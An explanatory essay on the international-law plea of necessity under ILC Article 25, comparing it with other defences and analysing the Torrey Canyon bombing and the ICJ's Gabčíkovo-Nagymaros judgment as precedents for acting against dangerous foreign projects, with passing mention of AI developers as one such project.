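# The plea of necessity in international law and action against catastrophic risks from foreign projects

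## What the plea of necessity is, and how it differs from self-defence

The plea of necessity is a state's claim that it is not responsible for breaking an international obligation because the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the 2001 Articles, sets out the conditions for the plea. The Commission (ILC) is the United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law. Governments have invoked necessity, or arguments close to it, to justify not paying debts, requisitioning property and banning seal hunting. The plea is also a possible legal basis for interfering with a project in one country that endangers people in another.

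Projects like that raise a problem because often nobody involved means any harm. For example, a private company might run a government-licensed chemical plant just inside one state's border, upwind of a city in the neighbouring state. Then one of the plant's storage tanks begins to crack. The state where the plant lies is the host state (the term also covers a state whose flag a dangerous ship flies), and the neighbour considering whether to intervene is the acting state. A dam, a laboratory or an AI developer could take the plant's place.

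International law regulates such projects but gives the neighbour little control over them. Alongside the 2001 Articles, the ILC drafted a separate set on preventing harm across borders, which covers activities "not prohibited by international law" that risk significant physical damage abroad. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its official commentary that a state at risk of harm may insist on preventive measures and on a part in managing the risk, but cannot veto the project. A host state that neglects prevention may be held responsible for the neglect, but this does not make the project unlawful.

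*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the right to life already obliges every state to deal with threats to life abroad that arise on its own territory. These include threats from AI systems, whether they appear at the design stage or after humans have lost control. The argument draws on a remark by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage, so it extends to AI only by analogy. Even if the analogy holds, it places a duty on the host state and does not settle what a neighbouring state may do while the danger is unfolding.

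### Obligation, breach and responsibility

The law of state responsibility governs what happens when a state breaks an international obligation. Robert Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012) describes the usual division between "primary" rules, which set out what states must do, and "secondary" rules, which set out the consequences of failing to do it. For example, a treaty that keeps a border open to trade contains primary rules, while the duty to compensate for the losses from closing that border is a secondary rule. The plea of necessity is also a secondary rule.

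Under Article 2 of the 2001 Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Conduct includes failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines in its waters and did not warn other states. The state need not have intended harm unless the particular obligation requires intent.

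Attribution covers everything that state organs do in their official capacity, from ministers down to local officials, and the acts of people under the state's instructions or control. It does not cover the acts of private people and companies as such. If a crowd seizes a foreign embassy, the government is responsible for its own failure to protect the building, but not for the seizure itself. A responsible state must stop the breach and make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or offering satisfaction such as a formal apology, alone or in combination.

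In the chemical plant example, the company caused the leak, so the host state is responsible only if it broke a duty of its own, such as a treaty promise to inspect the tanks. Suppose the acting state sends unarmed engineers across the border without permission to drain the cracked tank. The engineers are its agents, so their entry violates the host state's sovereignty. Under the basic rules, the acting state has committed a wrongful act and owes reparation, even though it averted the disaster, while the host state may owe nothing.

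The 2001 Articles list six defences that can change this result, called "circumstances precluding wrongfulness": consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure (an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible), distress and necessity. The ILC describes them as a shield rather than a sword. They remove responsibility for as long as the circumstance lasts, but the obligation itself survives. Normally the complaining state must establish responsibility, but a state that relies on a defence must prove it, partly because that state is often the only one that knows the facts.

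### The conditions of Article 25

The ILC worded Article 25 in the negative to show that the plea is exceptional and to discourage abuse. A state may not invoke necessity "unless" its act meets the requirements of paragraph 1, and even then the plea fails in the situations listed in paragraph 2. The two paragraphs set six conditions in all, and nearly all of them were at issue in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube.

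The act must protect an essential interest. The ILC declined to list which interests qualify, since that depends on the circumstances. States have pleaded necessity to protect the environment, the survival of the state in an emergency and the safety of civilians. Protecting the lives of a city's inhabitants would almost certainly qualify. The interest can also be one of the international community as a whole, so a state could in principle act against a danger to everyone.

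A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. The acting state has to establish the peril objectively; fear that something might go wrong is not enough. "Imminent" means close at hand, but the ICJ has accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The ILC also allows for some scientific uncertainty, provided the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. An engineering survey that shows the crack spreading would probably meet this standard, but a general suspicion of old tanks would not.

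The breach must be the only way to avert the peril. Most pleas about the plant would probably fail on this condition, because any lawful alternative defeats the plea, even if it costs more or is less convenient. Alternatives include cooperation with other states and action through international organisations. The acting state would have to explain why it could not evacuate the city or offer the host state money and experts. The plea also covers only what the danger strictly requires, so it might cover draining the tank but not wrecking the control room.

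The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community. This is judged by a reasonable assessment of all the competing interests, not just from the acting state's point of view. If the plant makes the chlorine for the host state's drinking water, a shutdown might endanger more people than the leak.

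Some obligations exclude the plea, either expressly or because of their purpose. The law of armed conflict is the main example, since states wrote it for emergencies. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states cannot invoke the plea under this law unless one of its rules explicitly allows it. The ICRC also warns against confusing the plea with military necessity, a concept within the law of armed conflict. In the plant example, a treaty between the two states that forbade unilateral entry even during an industrial accident would exclude the plea.

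Finally, the plea fails if the acting state contributed substantially to the situation, but not if its contribution was small or incidental. The ILC deliberately made this rule stricter than the matching one for distress and force majeure, which bars the defence only if the situation is "due" to the state's own conduct. A government that had knowingly supplied the host state with faulty tanks could not plead necessity when they cracked.

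The acting state has to decide for itself in the moment, but the ICJ said in the Danube case that the state is not the sole judge of whether it met these conditions. Other states can contest the plea, and a court can review it if it has jurisdiction, which it may not. In 1995 Canada seized the Spanish fishing ship *Estai* on the high seas and defended the arrest as necessary to stop overfishing. Spain sued, but the ICJ held that it had no jurisdiction, so nobody ever ruled on the argument.

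### What Articles 26 and 27 add

Under Article 26, none of the six defences can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule of general international law from which no departure is allowed. Under Article 27, a state whose plea succeeds may still have to resume compliance once the peril has passed and to compensate for material loss.

The ILC's list of clearly recognised peremptory norms includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. A state that used force against a dangerous foreign project would have to contend with Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force between states. No plea of necessity can excuse aggression, the gravest unlawful use of force. Lawyers disagree about whether the same bar covers every lesser use of force.

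Compensation under Article 27 differs from reparation because there is no wrong to repair. It covers only the material losses of the states directly affected, and the ILC left the acting state to agree with them on whether to pay and how much. The ILC included it for fairness, since otherwise a state could protect itself and leave an innocent neighbour to bear the losses.

### Self-defence, countermeasures and distress

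Self-defence is the defence most often confused with necessity. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that stays within that right does not breach the prohibition of force. A cracking tank is not an armed attack, however many people the gas would kill, but it would be one if the host state released the gas on purpose, as a weapon. Self-defence also has a necessity requirement, but that only limits how much force the defending state may use.

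Some of the confusion between necessity and self-defence goes back to the *Caroline*, a ship carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed it. Secretary of State Daniel Webster answered that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". People often cite the incident as a case of self-defence, but the ILC reads it as a case of necessity, from a time when the law on force had a quite different basis.

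A countermeasure is a breach that a state commits to make another state stop its own prior breach. It must not involve force, it must be proportionate to the injury, and the state taking it must normally first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. If the host state had broken its promise to inspect the tanks, the acting state could, for example, suspend a trade concession until inspections resumed. It could not do so if the host state had inspected everything properly and the tank cracked anyway, because the host state would have committed no breach. Countermeasures also work by putting pressure on the other state, so they are of limited use when a tank may fail tomorrow.

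Distress covers an official who breaks a rule because there is no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The typical case is a pilot who enters foreign airspace in a storm. If gas from the plant overcame the crew of one of the acting state's patrol helicopters, the pilot could land across the border without permission. The city's inhabitants are not in the pilot's care, and the ILC treats general emergencies like theirs as cases of necessity.

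Consent requires that the host state agreed, self-defence that it attacked, and countermeasures that it broke the law. Force majeure and distress do not depend on the host state's conduct, but force majeure covers only conduct over which the acting state had no real choice, and distress covers only the protection of the few people in an official's charge. Necessity is therefore the only defence that, whatever the host state has done, is open to a state that deliberately breaks an obligation in order to protect a whole population. Article 25 does not require the host state to be at fault. The host state's conduct can still matter, because if it offers to drain the tank itself, there is another way to remove the danger.

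In an older example, from 1893, Russia invoked necessity although nobody had broken a rule. It feared that unrestricted hunting would wipe out a population of fur seals in an area of the high seas that no international regulation covered. It banned the hunting by decree, told Britain that this was a provisional measure of "absolute necessity", and offered to negotiate a longer-term settlement.

The same feature makes the plea dangerous, because a state can invoke it against countries that bear no responsibility for the situation. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* makes this point and quotes James Crawford, who guided the 2001 Articles to completion, as placing necessity at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law". The ILC's classic example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, which the German chancellor defended with the words "necessity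 knows no law".

### Whether Article 25 is already law

The 2001 Articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only so far as they match customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they are legally required to. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of debates among governments in late 2025, several states wanted to turn the Articles into a convention, while others feared that negotiations would unsettle a text that already largely reflected custom. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* list of resolutions shows that the General Assembly adopted a further resolution on 15 December 2025. It will return to the question in 2028.

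Sloane doubts that Article 25 in particular reflects custom. In 1997 the ICJ declared necessity part of customary law, citing only the ILC's draft and not examining what states had done. The ILC relied on that statement when it completed the Articles in 2001, and in 2004 the ICJ applied Article 25 as custom, again without analysis. Sloane calls this circular. He also worries about moving such a defence from national legal systems, where courts and legislatures keep it in check, into international law, which lacks reliable equivalents.

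Manton's *Necessity in International Law* (2016) defends the plea as a safety valve, without which international law would be too rigid to last. Manton argues that the plea has deeper roots in custom than critics allow, and that custom also restrains it. Sloane's point about the reasoning is hard to answer, since two bodies that cite each other add no evidence of state practice, but it has had little effect in court. Investment tribunals, the ICJ and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea have all treated the plea as custom. Whether they were right depends on what states have done when they had no lawful way to stop a danger from outside, and on how other states reacted.

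## The Torrey Canyon, 1967: Britain bombs a foreign oil tanker

In March 1967 British aircraft bombed a Liberian-flagged oil tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, which had run aground off Cornwall and was polluting the coast. The wreck lay on the high seas, where normally only a ship's flag state may act against it. The International Law Commission treats the incident as part of the state practice behind Article 25. It resembles the cracked chemical tank more closely than the disputes over seals and fish do, because it began with an accident.

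### The wreck and the attempts to deal with it

The *Torrey Canyon* was a 297-metre supertanker on its way from Kuwait to a refinery in Wales. According to Rares (2017), in *Ships that Changed the Law*, a Bermudian company with an American oil company among its shareholders owned the ship, Italians crewed it, and BP, which then belonged partly to the British government, had chartered it. i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* puts the cargo at 119,328 tons of crude oil.

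At about 8:50 on the morning of Saturday 18 March the ship struck the Seven Stones reef, between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly. About 30,000 tons of oil escaped almost immediately. The slick was 8 miles long by nightfall and 20 miles the next day.

The Royal Navy began spraying the oil with detergent within 12 hours. The "detergent" was a highly toxic mixture of solvents and emulsifiers, and Cedre, a French pollution-response organisation, estimates on its page *Torrey Canyon* that the clean-up used around 10,000 tonnes of it. According to Cedre, shores that were left oiled recovered in 5 to 8 years, while those affected by the mixture of oil and detergent took 9 to 10.

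Most of the oil was still in the ship. Ministers could pump it out, refloat the ship and tow it away, or burn the oil. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, explained their choice to Parliament (Hansard, 1967). Pumping would have been best, but the ship's own pumps were out of action. Using another vessel's pumps would have taken weeks or months of calm weather, and a spark could have ignited the gases on board.

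So the government let a Dutch salvage company, working for the owners, try to refloat the ship on the spring tides, which were due to peak on 27 and 28 March. The Navy's chief salvage officer also thought they had a real chance of succeeding. An explosion on 21 March killed the captain of the salvage team, but the work went on.

Ministers regarded fire as the riskiest option. Another tanker had burned for months in the Persian Gulf and lost only about half its oil. Bombs might have split the tanks and released up to 90,000 tons of oil without igniting it. Then, on Sunday 26 March, gales broke the ship in two, and by the next day it was in three pieces. Scientists had burned 1,000 gallons of crude on a lake but failed to light a patch of oil floating on the sea. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, called the decision to bomb "a great gamble" in a statement recorded in Hansard.

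Naval aircraft attacked just before four o'clock on Tuesday 28 March, and the Royal Air Force dropped aviation fuel to feed the fire. According to Rares, the aircraft dropped petrol, napalm and 28 tonnes of bombs that day, and about a quarter of the bombs missed. The fire died down, and the aircraft returned on each of the next two days.

Jenkins told Parliament that the bombing had destroyed almost all the remaining oil, and the ILC calls the operation successful. But Rares thinks it achieved little, because almost the whole cargo had leaked out before the first bomb fell. Oil polluted about 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of the French coast.

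### What Britain said about the law

Ministers gave Parliament no legal argument for the bombing. Wilson said on 4 April that many members would be surprised to learn that the reef lay outside British territorial waters, and that this had not deterred the government. He said the government would have acted contrary to normal international law if it had decided this was required. One MP asked in writing what thought the government had given to the legal implications. According to Hansard, Wilson only referred him to his statement and to a government report on the disaster.

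Ministers had been more cautious earlier. On 20 March the defence secretary told the Commons that the government could not set fire to the ship until the owners agreed. Sir Keith Joseph, speaking for the opposition, called this change "the great mystery of legality" and suspected that the later boasting hid an early fear of the law. Another MP, Elystan Morgan, argued that the *Torrey Canyon* was still a ship for the first eight days, and that bombing a ship would have had serious repercussions in international law, whereas bombing a wreck was a different matter. According to Hansard, in the week of the bombing a government solicitor discussed Britain's possible liability with solicitors for the owners and insurers.

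Emanuelli says in *The Right of Intervention of Coastal States on the High Seas* that Britain answered its critics by invoking a right of self-protection under general principles of international law. The ILC, by contrast, says that Britain offered no legal justification and only stressed the extreme danger and the failure of other means. Even if Emanuelli is right, self-protection is an older and looser idea than the plea of necessity. A state that invokes it does not commit itself to showing that it had no other way to avert the danger or that it weighed the interests of others.

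Liberia, the flag state, does not seem to have objected. According to Hansard, its government opened an inquiry in Genoa, with a British official present, into the grounding, not the bombing. The inquiry blamed the ship's master. But Emanuelli reports that the Chamber of Shipping, a British industry body, thought the bombing set a very dangerous precedent, and that the French government complained that the bombing had sent more oil to the French coast.

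When a man who leased an English island claimed damages from the ship's owners, their lawyers argued that the bombs had released most of the oil, without the owners' consent. Britain and France also made claims against the owners, and in July 1967 British lawyers had a sister ship arrested in Singapore to secure payment. The owners settled in November 1969 for £3 million, which the two governments split evenly, according to the Congressional Record. The settlement did not resolve whether Britain owed anything for the destroyed ship.

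### Whether silence meant acceptance

The ILC's commentary covers the incident in one paragraph, which includes the sentence "No international protest resulted." The commentary then relies on the incident and a handful of other cases to conclude that, on balance, state practice and judicial decisions support the plea.

The incident is weak evidence that customary law recognises a plea of necessity. A state's conduct counts towards customary law only if the state believes the law allows it, and Wilson's remarks to Parliament show little sign of that belief. He said the government had been ready to act against the law, which is hardly a claim to a legal excuse.

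The silence of other states is also hard to interpret. States can accept a legal claim by not objecting to it, but Britain made no claim that clearly matched the plea of necessity.

Liberia also had little reason to protest. Its connection to the ship was mainly a registration, and according to a reference book quoted by one MP, Liberia exercised no control over the operations of ships under its flag. Other coastal states might one day want to do the same as Britain. France did complain, but about extra pollution rather than Liberia's rights.

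Sloane thinks the lack of protest arguably supports Article 25 as customary law, but calls the inference "far from clear or robust". He points out that states soon made a treaty on the subject, which suggests that they preferred clear rules to letting each threatened state judge for itself. The treaty does not settle the matter either, since states often write down rules they already accept.

The treaty negotiations began with the same uncertainty. Governments asked the lawyers drafting the treaty how far a threatened state "can, or should be enabled to" act against a foreign ship, which leaves open whether the right already existed. The incident is therefore good evidence that states will tolerate this kind of act in these circumstances, but much weaker evidence that they considered it legally excused.

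### How the facts fit Article 25

Britain would probably have won if it had pleaded necessity and a court had applied today's test. The interest at stake was the coast of south-west England, with its wildlife and a tourist trade that Wilson valued at more than £100 million a year.

The peril was easy to prove because oil was already on the beaches and everyone could see where it came from. The ILC notes that in cases about the environment or large structures, experts may disagree about whether there is a danger at all. Here the main uncertainty was how much oil remained in the tanks. If Rares is right that they were nearly empty, Britain bombed the wreck for little benefit, but the peril has to be judged on the evidence Britain had at the time.

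Britain spent ten days on other means before bombing the ship. It sprayed the oil, ruled out pumping and waited for the salvage company until the ship broke apart. The choice of bombs is the weak point in the case for necessity. Jenkins said the government had always been advised that explosive charges laid on the deck would be more precise than bombs, but that rough weather later in the first week had made it impossible to lay them. Opposition members asked why nobody had laid them in the calm first days.

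The delay in bombing helped Britain's legal case, because an earlier attack would have come while the salvage company might still have saved the ship. But critics thought the delay had let more oil reach the coast. A state in the same position today would also have to explain why it did not ask the flag state for permission.

The interests harmed by the bombing were small. Gales had already destroyed the ship as a working vessel, and its cargo was running into the sea. Liberia had jurisdiction over a wreck in three pieces, and the owners lost only what was left of it, though a United States judge, Metzner, later wrote that the bombing had caused the complete loss of ship and cargo.

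If the bombing sent more oil to the French coast, Britain protected its own beaches partly by harming France's. Article 25 mainly concerns the state whose rights the acting state breached, here Liberia, but a court weighing the competing interests would have to include France's.

Britain had not contributed substantially to the danger. BP had chartered the ship and the British government owned part of BP, but the Liberian inquiry found that the grounding was entirely the master's fault. Members of Parliament complained that the government had ignored warnings about oil pollution throughout 1966. Better preparation might have reduced the damage, but it would not have kept the ship off the reef.

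Another possible objection is that necessity cannot excuse aggression, and British aircraft had dropped napalm on a Liberian-flagged ship. However, nobody seems to have described the bombing as an attack on Liberia.

### From a plea to a treaty right

According to Hansard, Britain called for an extraordinary meeting of the council of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, the UN shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization, on 4 and 5 May 1967. It argued there that the law did not adequately protect countries that had no stake in a ship or its cargo but whose territory an accident might affect.

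The agency set up a legal committee, which drafted a treaty on intervention at sea after oil pollution accidents. A conference in Brussels adopted it in November 1969, along with a second treaty that made tanker owners liable for pollution damage.

Article I of the intervention convention lets a state take such measures on the high seas "as may be necessary" against grave and imminent danger to its coastline or related interests. The danger must come from oil pollution, or the threat of it, after an accident at sea, and major harm must be reasonably likely. The convention does not list the permitted measures, so they could range from towing a ship away to destroying it.

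Other articles regulate how the state uses this right. Before acting, it must consult the other affected states, especially the flag state. It must also notify the people and companies whose interests it expects to affect, and consider their views. It may skip these steps in extreme urgency. It must do its best to avoid risk to human life, and afterwards it must report what it did.

The measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage and must not go beyond what is reasonably necessary. To judge this, the state must consider how likely the damage is if it does nothing, whether the measures are likely to work, and how much damage the measures themselves may cause. If it exceeds these limits, it must pay compensation for the damage caused by the excess. Either side can take a dispute to conciliation and, if that fails, to compulsory arbitration.

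This is considerably better for the coastal state than Article 25. A state that stays within the convention breaks no obligation to the other parties, so it needs no excuse. It has to show its measures were reasonable, which is easier than showing they were the only way.

The rules on proof and payment differ too. According to Emanuelli, a coastal state owes compensation under the convention only if its measures were excessive, and the claimant, not the state, has to prove that they were. He thinks proving this will be difficult, since what seemed reasonable just after an accident may look different once the danger is over. He also expects coastal states to use the urgency exception freely, and doubts that the sanctions will restrain them.

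In return, states accepted narrow limits on the right. It covers only oil. The conference recommended studying an extension to other harmful substances, and a protocol to the convention followed in 1973. The right does not cover warships, state ships on non-commercial service, deliberate discharges or accidents at seabed installations. Emanuelli reads it as excluding ships registered in states that have not joined the convention, so a country threatened by such a ship would still need to plead necessity.

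### Why the incident is a limited precedent

The *Torrey Canyon* was on the high seas, and the 1969 convention applies only there. Britain overrode Liberia's authority over a ship, but its aircraft did not enter Liberian territory or interfere with anything Liberia was doing. Most dangerous projects are inside the host state's territory, where interference also violates its sovereignty and the host state can say it is dealing with the problem itself. If the tanker had run aground in a French harbour, Britain would have needed France's permission to bomb it, or a much stronger argument for acting without it.

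The harm had also begun before Britain acted. The first 30,000 tons of oil were already in the sea, so nobody had to rely on a British forecast, and ten days of failed attempts had shown that the alternatives did not work. A state that wants to stop a dam or a laboratory before anything has gone wrong has neither kind of evidence. The nearest equivalent in 1967 would have been to bomb the *Torrey Canyon* on the evening of 17 March, while it was still afloat and its master believed that his course would take it clear of the Isles of Scilly.

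## The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams: Hungary's plea and why it failed

In 1989 Hungary stopped work on two Danube dams that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. It argued that the dams would ruin the river and endanger Budapest's drinking water, and that a "state of ecological necessity" excused the breach. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997. Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon* when oil was already on the beaches, whereas Hungary was trying to prevent harm that had not yet happened and that its own scientists could not predict with confidence. The judgment is therefore the main authority on how certain a danger must be before a state may break an obligation to avert it.

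### The treaty and the two dams

Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed the treaty on 16 September 1977, when both were communist states. They wanted electricity, easier navigation and flood protection on the 200 kilometres of river between Bratislava and Budapest. They agreed to split the costs and the electricity equally and to own the main works together, as a "single and indivisible" system.

A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would hold the Danube back in a reservoir of 60 square kilometres and send most of the water into a canal on the Czechoslovak side. The canal would feed a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo and return the water to the river. About 120 kilometres downstream, at Nagymaros in Hungary, the two states would build a second dam with a much smaller power station.

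The Gabčíkovo station was to run mainly in "peak mode", storing water and releasing it twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, says this meant holding back the river for 10 to 18 hours. The surges would have made the water downstream rise and fall like a tide, and the Nagymaros dam was meant mainly to even them out and keep the river navigable. Nagy was one of Hungary's lawyers in the case and says he is not impartial.

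Work began in 1978. In 1983 Hungary asked to slow it down, mainly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 the two governments agreed to speed it up again. On 13 May the Hungarian government gave in to fierce criticism at home and suspended work at Nagymaros. In July it also suspended preparations for closing the riverbed at Dunakiliti, and on 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros altogether. By then the Dunakiliti dam was 90 per cent complete, and builders at Nagymaros had put up some dykes and a temporary dam to protect the construction site.

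Czechoslovakia protested and offered to negotiate limits on peak operation. When talks failed, it built a substitute known as Variant C, a dam at Čunovo, where it owned both banks. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty at an end. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up on 1 January 1993, and a few months later the two governments agreed to put it to the ICJ.

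### Hungary's predictions and Slovakia's answers

Hungary's first concern was the old riverbed beside the canal. Apart from the water for the river's side-arms, the plan guaranteed it only 50 cubic metres of water per second, or up to 200 in the growing season. Nagy puts this at 2 to 3 per cent of the river's flow, over a stretch of 41 kilometres.

Hungary predicted that the groundwater level would drop across most of the Szigetköz, the large floodplain island on its side of the border. The Danube had always fed this groundwater and would now drain it. Stagnant water from the reservoir would seep in instead, and the groundwater's quality would decline over the years. Hungary said that the animals and plants of the river and its floodplain would die out.

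Hungary's concern at Nagymaros was Budapest's water supply. Two-thirds of the city's water came from wells in the affected area, which draw river water that has filtered through the bank of the Danube. Hungary argued that the dam would make the river cut into its bed downstream, lowering the water level and reducing the wells' yield. It also argued that the filtering layer would shrink or even disappear, and that the water would get dirtier.

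Slovakia first argued that only the law of treaties determines when a state may stop performing a treaty, and that that law does not recognise necessity. It also doubted that an "ecological" necessity could excuse any breach.

On the facts, Slovakia accepted that problems might have arisen but called Hungary's account exaggerated. The two governments had never agreed on how peak operation would work, so Slovakia thought Hungary was worrying about extreme conditions that might never occur. Engineers could have left more water in the old bed and used underwater weirs to supply the side-arms. According to Nagy, Slovakia also treated the environmental argument as a pretext, first for economic and later for political aims.

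### The judgment, step by step

The Court began by rejecting Slovakia's argument about the law of treaties. In paragraph 47 it explained that this law determines whether a treaty is in force, while the law of state responsibility determines what follows when a state breaks it. Hungary could therefore plead necessity. But in paragraph 48 the Court noted that, by pleading it, Hungary had implied that its conduct would otherwise be unlawful. Hungary also accepted that it would have to compensate Czechoslovakia even if the plea succeeded.

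Hungary and Slovakia agreed that the test was Article 33 of the ILC's 1980 draft, the forerunner of Article 25. The draft protected only the acting state's own essential interests, a limit the ILC later dropped. In paragraphs 51 and 52, the Court said that customary law recognises the plea, but only on an exceptional basis, and that a state must meet all the conditions together.

In paragraph 53, the Court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for its natural environment related to an essential interest. It followed the ILC's view that such an interest is not limited to the state's survival and can include protecting the ecology of part of its territory.

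The Court began to reject the plea in paragraph 54, where it considered whether a peril existed. Both sides had filed a great deal of scientific evidence, but the Court did not decide whose was better. It asked what Hungary had been able to establish in 1989, and Hungary's own documents from that year did not help its case. In June the deputy prime minister had told Czechoslovakia about the findings of a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The committee considered the risk unacceptable but admitted that "we do not have adequate knowledge of the consequences" and that nobody could say the harm was certain. The Court held that such doubts, however serious, could not by themselves establish a peril.

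According to paragraph 55, the dangers upstream of the Nagymaros dam were long-term and uncertain, and they depended on how far Gabčíkovo ran in peak mode, which had not been settled. The danger downstream looked more serious and more pressing because it concerned Budapest's water. But builders had been digging gravel and other material out of the downstream riverbed since before 1980, and the bed had already reached the depth the treaty required. Much of the damage Hungary feared therefore did not come from the project.

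Hungary also had other ways to respond. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below the dam to replace what the current carried off, or treated river water to make it drinkable. Both governments agreed that treatment was possible, and the Court did not regard its higher cost as decisive.

The Court reasoned in the same way about Gabčíkovo in paragraph 56. The damage would have come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess, so the peril was not "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'". Hungary could also have controlled part of the flow, because the Dunakiliti dam stood on its territory. Article 14 of the treaty allowed either state to take extra water if it gave up a corresponding share of the electricity.

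In paragraph 57 the Court added that negotiations were under way which might have changed the project without any need to abandon it. It also found that even if there had been a state of necessity, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, and then stopped it three months later.

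This last reason is the least convincing. Hungary said the early studies had been inadequate, and the Court answered only that Hungary had presumably known what there was to know at the time. Read broadly, this would deny the plea to any state that joined a project in good faith and later learned it was dangerous. The ILC's 2001 requirement that the contribution be substantial reduces the problem, but tribunals have since disagreed about how to apply it, as in the cases on Argentina's financial crisis.

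In paragraph 58 the Court said it did not need to consider whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. In paragraph 59 it concluded that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the works.

### How a distant peril can be imminent

Paragraph 54, on imminence, matters most for other cases. The Court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity", but accepted that a distant peril also counts as imminent once a state has established that it is "certain and inevitable".

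For example, engineers might prove that corrosion will burst a tank at the chemical plant in about fifteen years. On the Court's reading of "imminent", the city downwind faces imminent peril as soon as the engineers prove this, whereas in the ordinary sense the peril is not imminent until shortly before the tank fails.

"Inevitable" must mean that the harm will follow if the project continues unchanged. If it meant that nothing could prevent the harm, a state would have no reason to break an obligation in order to prevent it.

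The Court's reading relaxes the condition on when the harm will come, but not on how likely it must be. If anything, a distant danger has to be more certain than a close one. The Court accepted that the word "peril" implies risk, so a state threatened next week presumably does not have to prove that disaster is certain, but a state threatened in fifteen years apparently does.

There is a reason to treat near and distant perils differently, since fifteen years leave time for measurement and negotiation. But that time also makes it harder for the acting state to show that the breach was the only way to avert the peril, which is the next condition. If the tank will hold for fifteen years, the state can usually try something lawful first, so its plea will often fail even if the peril counts as imminent.

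The exception is a danger that can only be stopped long before it does any damage. Nagy says Hungary feared something like this for the groundwater under the floodplain, which pollutants from the reservoir might have spoiled irreversibly. The Court did not ask whether 1989 was the last chance to prevent that. It probably was not, because Hungary still controlled the Dunakiliti dam and nobody could fill the planned reservoir without it. But a court that ignored this question in another case could require a state to wait for complete proof until it was too late to stop the harm.

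### Scientific uncertainty and the precautionary principle

In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission quoted the Court's passage on distant perils with approval. But it allowed for scientific uncertainty by requiring only that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establish the peril.

The Court and the ILC seem to differ on dangers that are well documented but may never materialise. Suppose engineers agree that the corroding tank has a one-in-three chance of bursting in the next fifteen years. The acting state could argue that it has clearly established a peril in the ILC's sense, because the evidence for those odds is good. But the argument would fail under the Court's test for distant perils, because a one-in-three chance is not "certain and inevitable".

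One way to reconcile the two is to read the ILC as describing the quality of the evidence and the Court as describing the timing of the harm. This works for a danger that is close. It does not settle whether a state can plead necessity when a disaster is likely but distant, a case the ILC did not address. An asteroid that might hit the Earth raises the same question, though its chance of impact can be calculated more precisely.

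The precautionary principle goes further than either of them. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on environment and development in 1992. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. The ILC did not mention the principle when it discussed uncertainty under Article 25.

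According to Nagy, Hungary read the principle as shifting the burden of proof. A state planning an activity likely to damage a neighbour's environment would have to show that it would not do so, or else change or abandon the activity. Under the plea of necessity, however, doubt about the danger counts against the state that breaks its obligation.

The precautionary principle also differs from the plea of necessity because it is about how states should deal with risk while keeping to their obligations. Principle 15 does not mention breaking a treaty or entering another country's territory, so a state could accept the principle completely and still have no excuse for a breach.

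### Whether the Court avoided precaution

Nagy thinks the Court circumvented the precautionary principle, and suggests it could have reached a different result if the principle had been established in 1997. He concedes that it was not yet established. States had only begun to write precaution into treaties in the late 1980s, and the Rio Declaration came three years after Hungary stopped work. Lawyers also disagreed about what level of risk triggers the principle and who should bear the cost. Nagy argues that these disagreements would hardly have mattered here, because the risk was enormous and Hungary wanted to reduce the uncertainty, not to abandon the project.

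Between May and October 1989, Hungary temporarily halted work for further studies, which is a typical precautionary measure. But on 27 October it gave up the Nagymaros dam for good, and this was not a way to learn more about the danger.

Hungary did not base its plea on the precautionary principle either. By Nagy's own account, it used the principle mainly to accuse Czechoslovakia of failing to investigate the risks, and defended the suspension on grounds of necessity. In the judgment, the principle appears as one of Hungary's reasons for ending the treaty in 1992.

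The Court held that the two states could bring new environmental standards into the project by agreement, through the treaty's own clauses on water quality and nature. It noted that both accepted the need for precautionary measures but disagreed about what this meant for the dams. It said that environmental protection requires "vigilance and prevention" because damage is often irreversible. But it never considered whether the threat of irreversible damage should lower the standard of proof for a peril.

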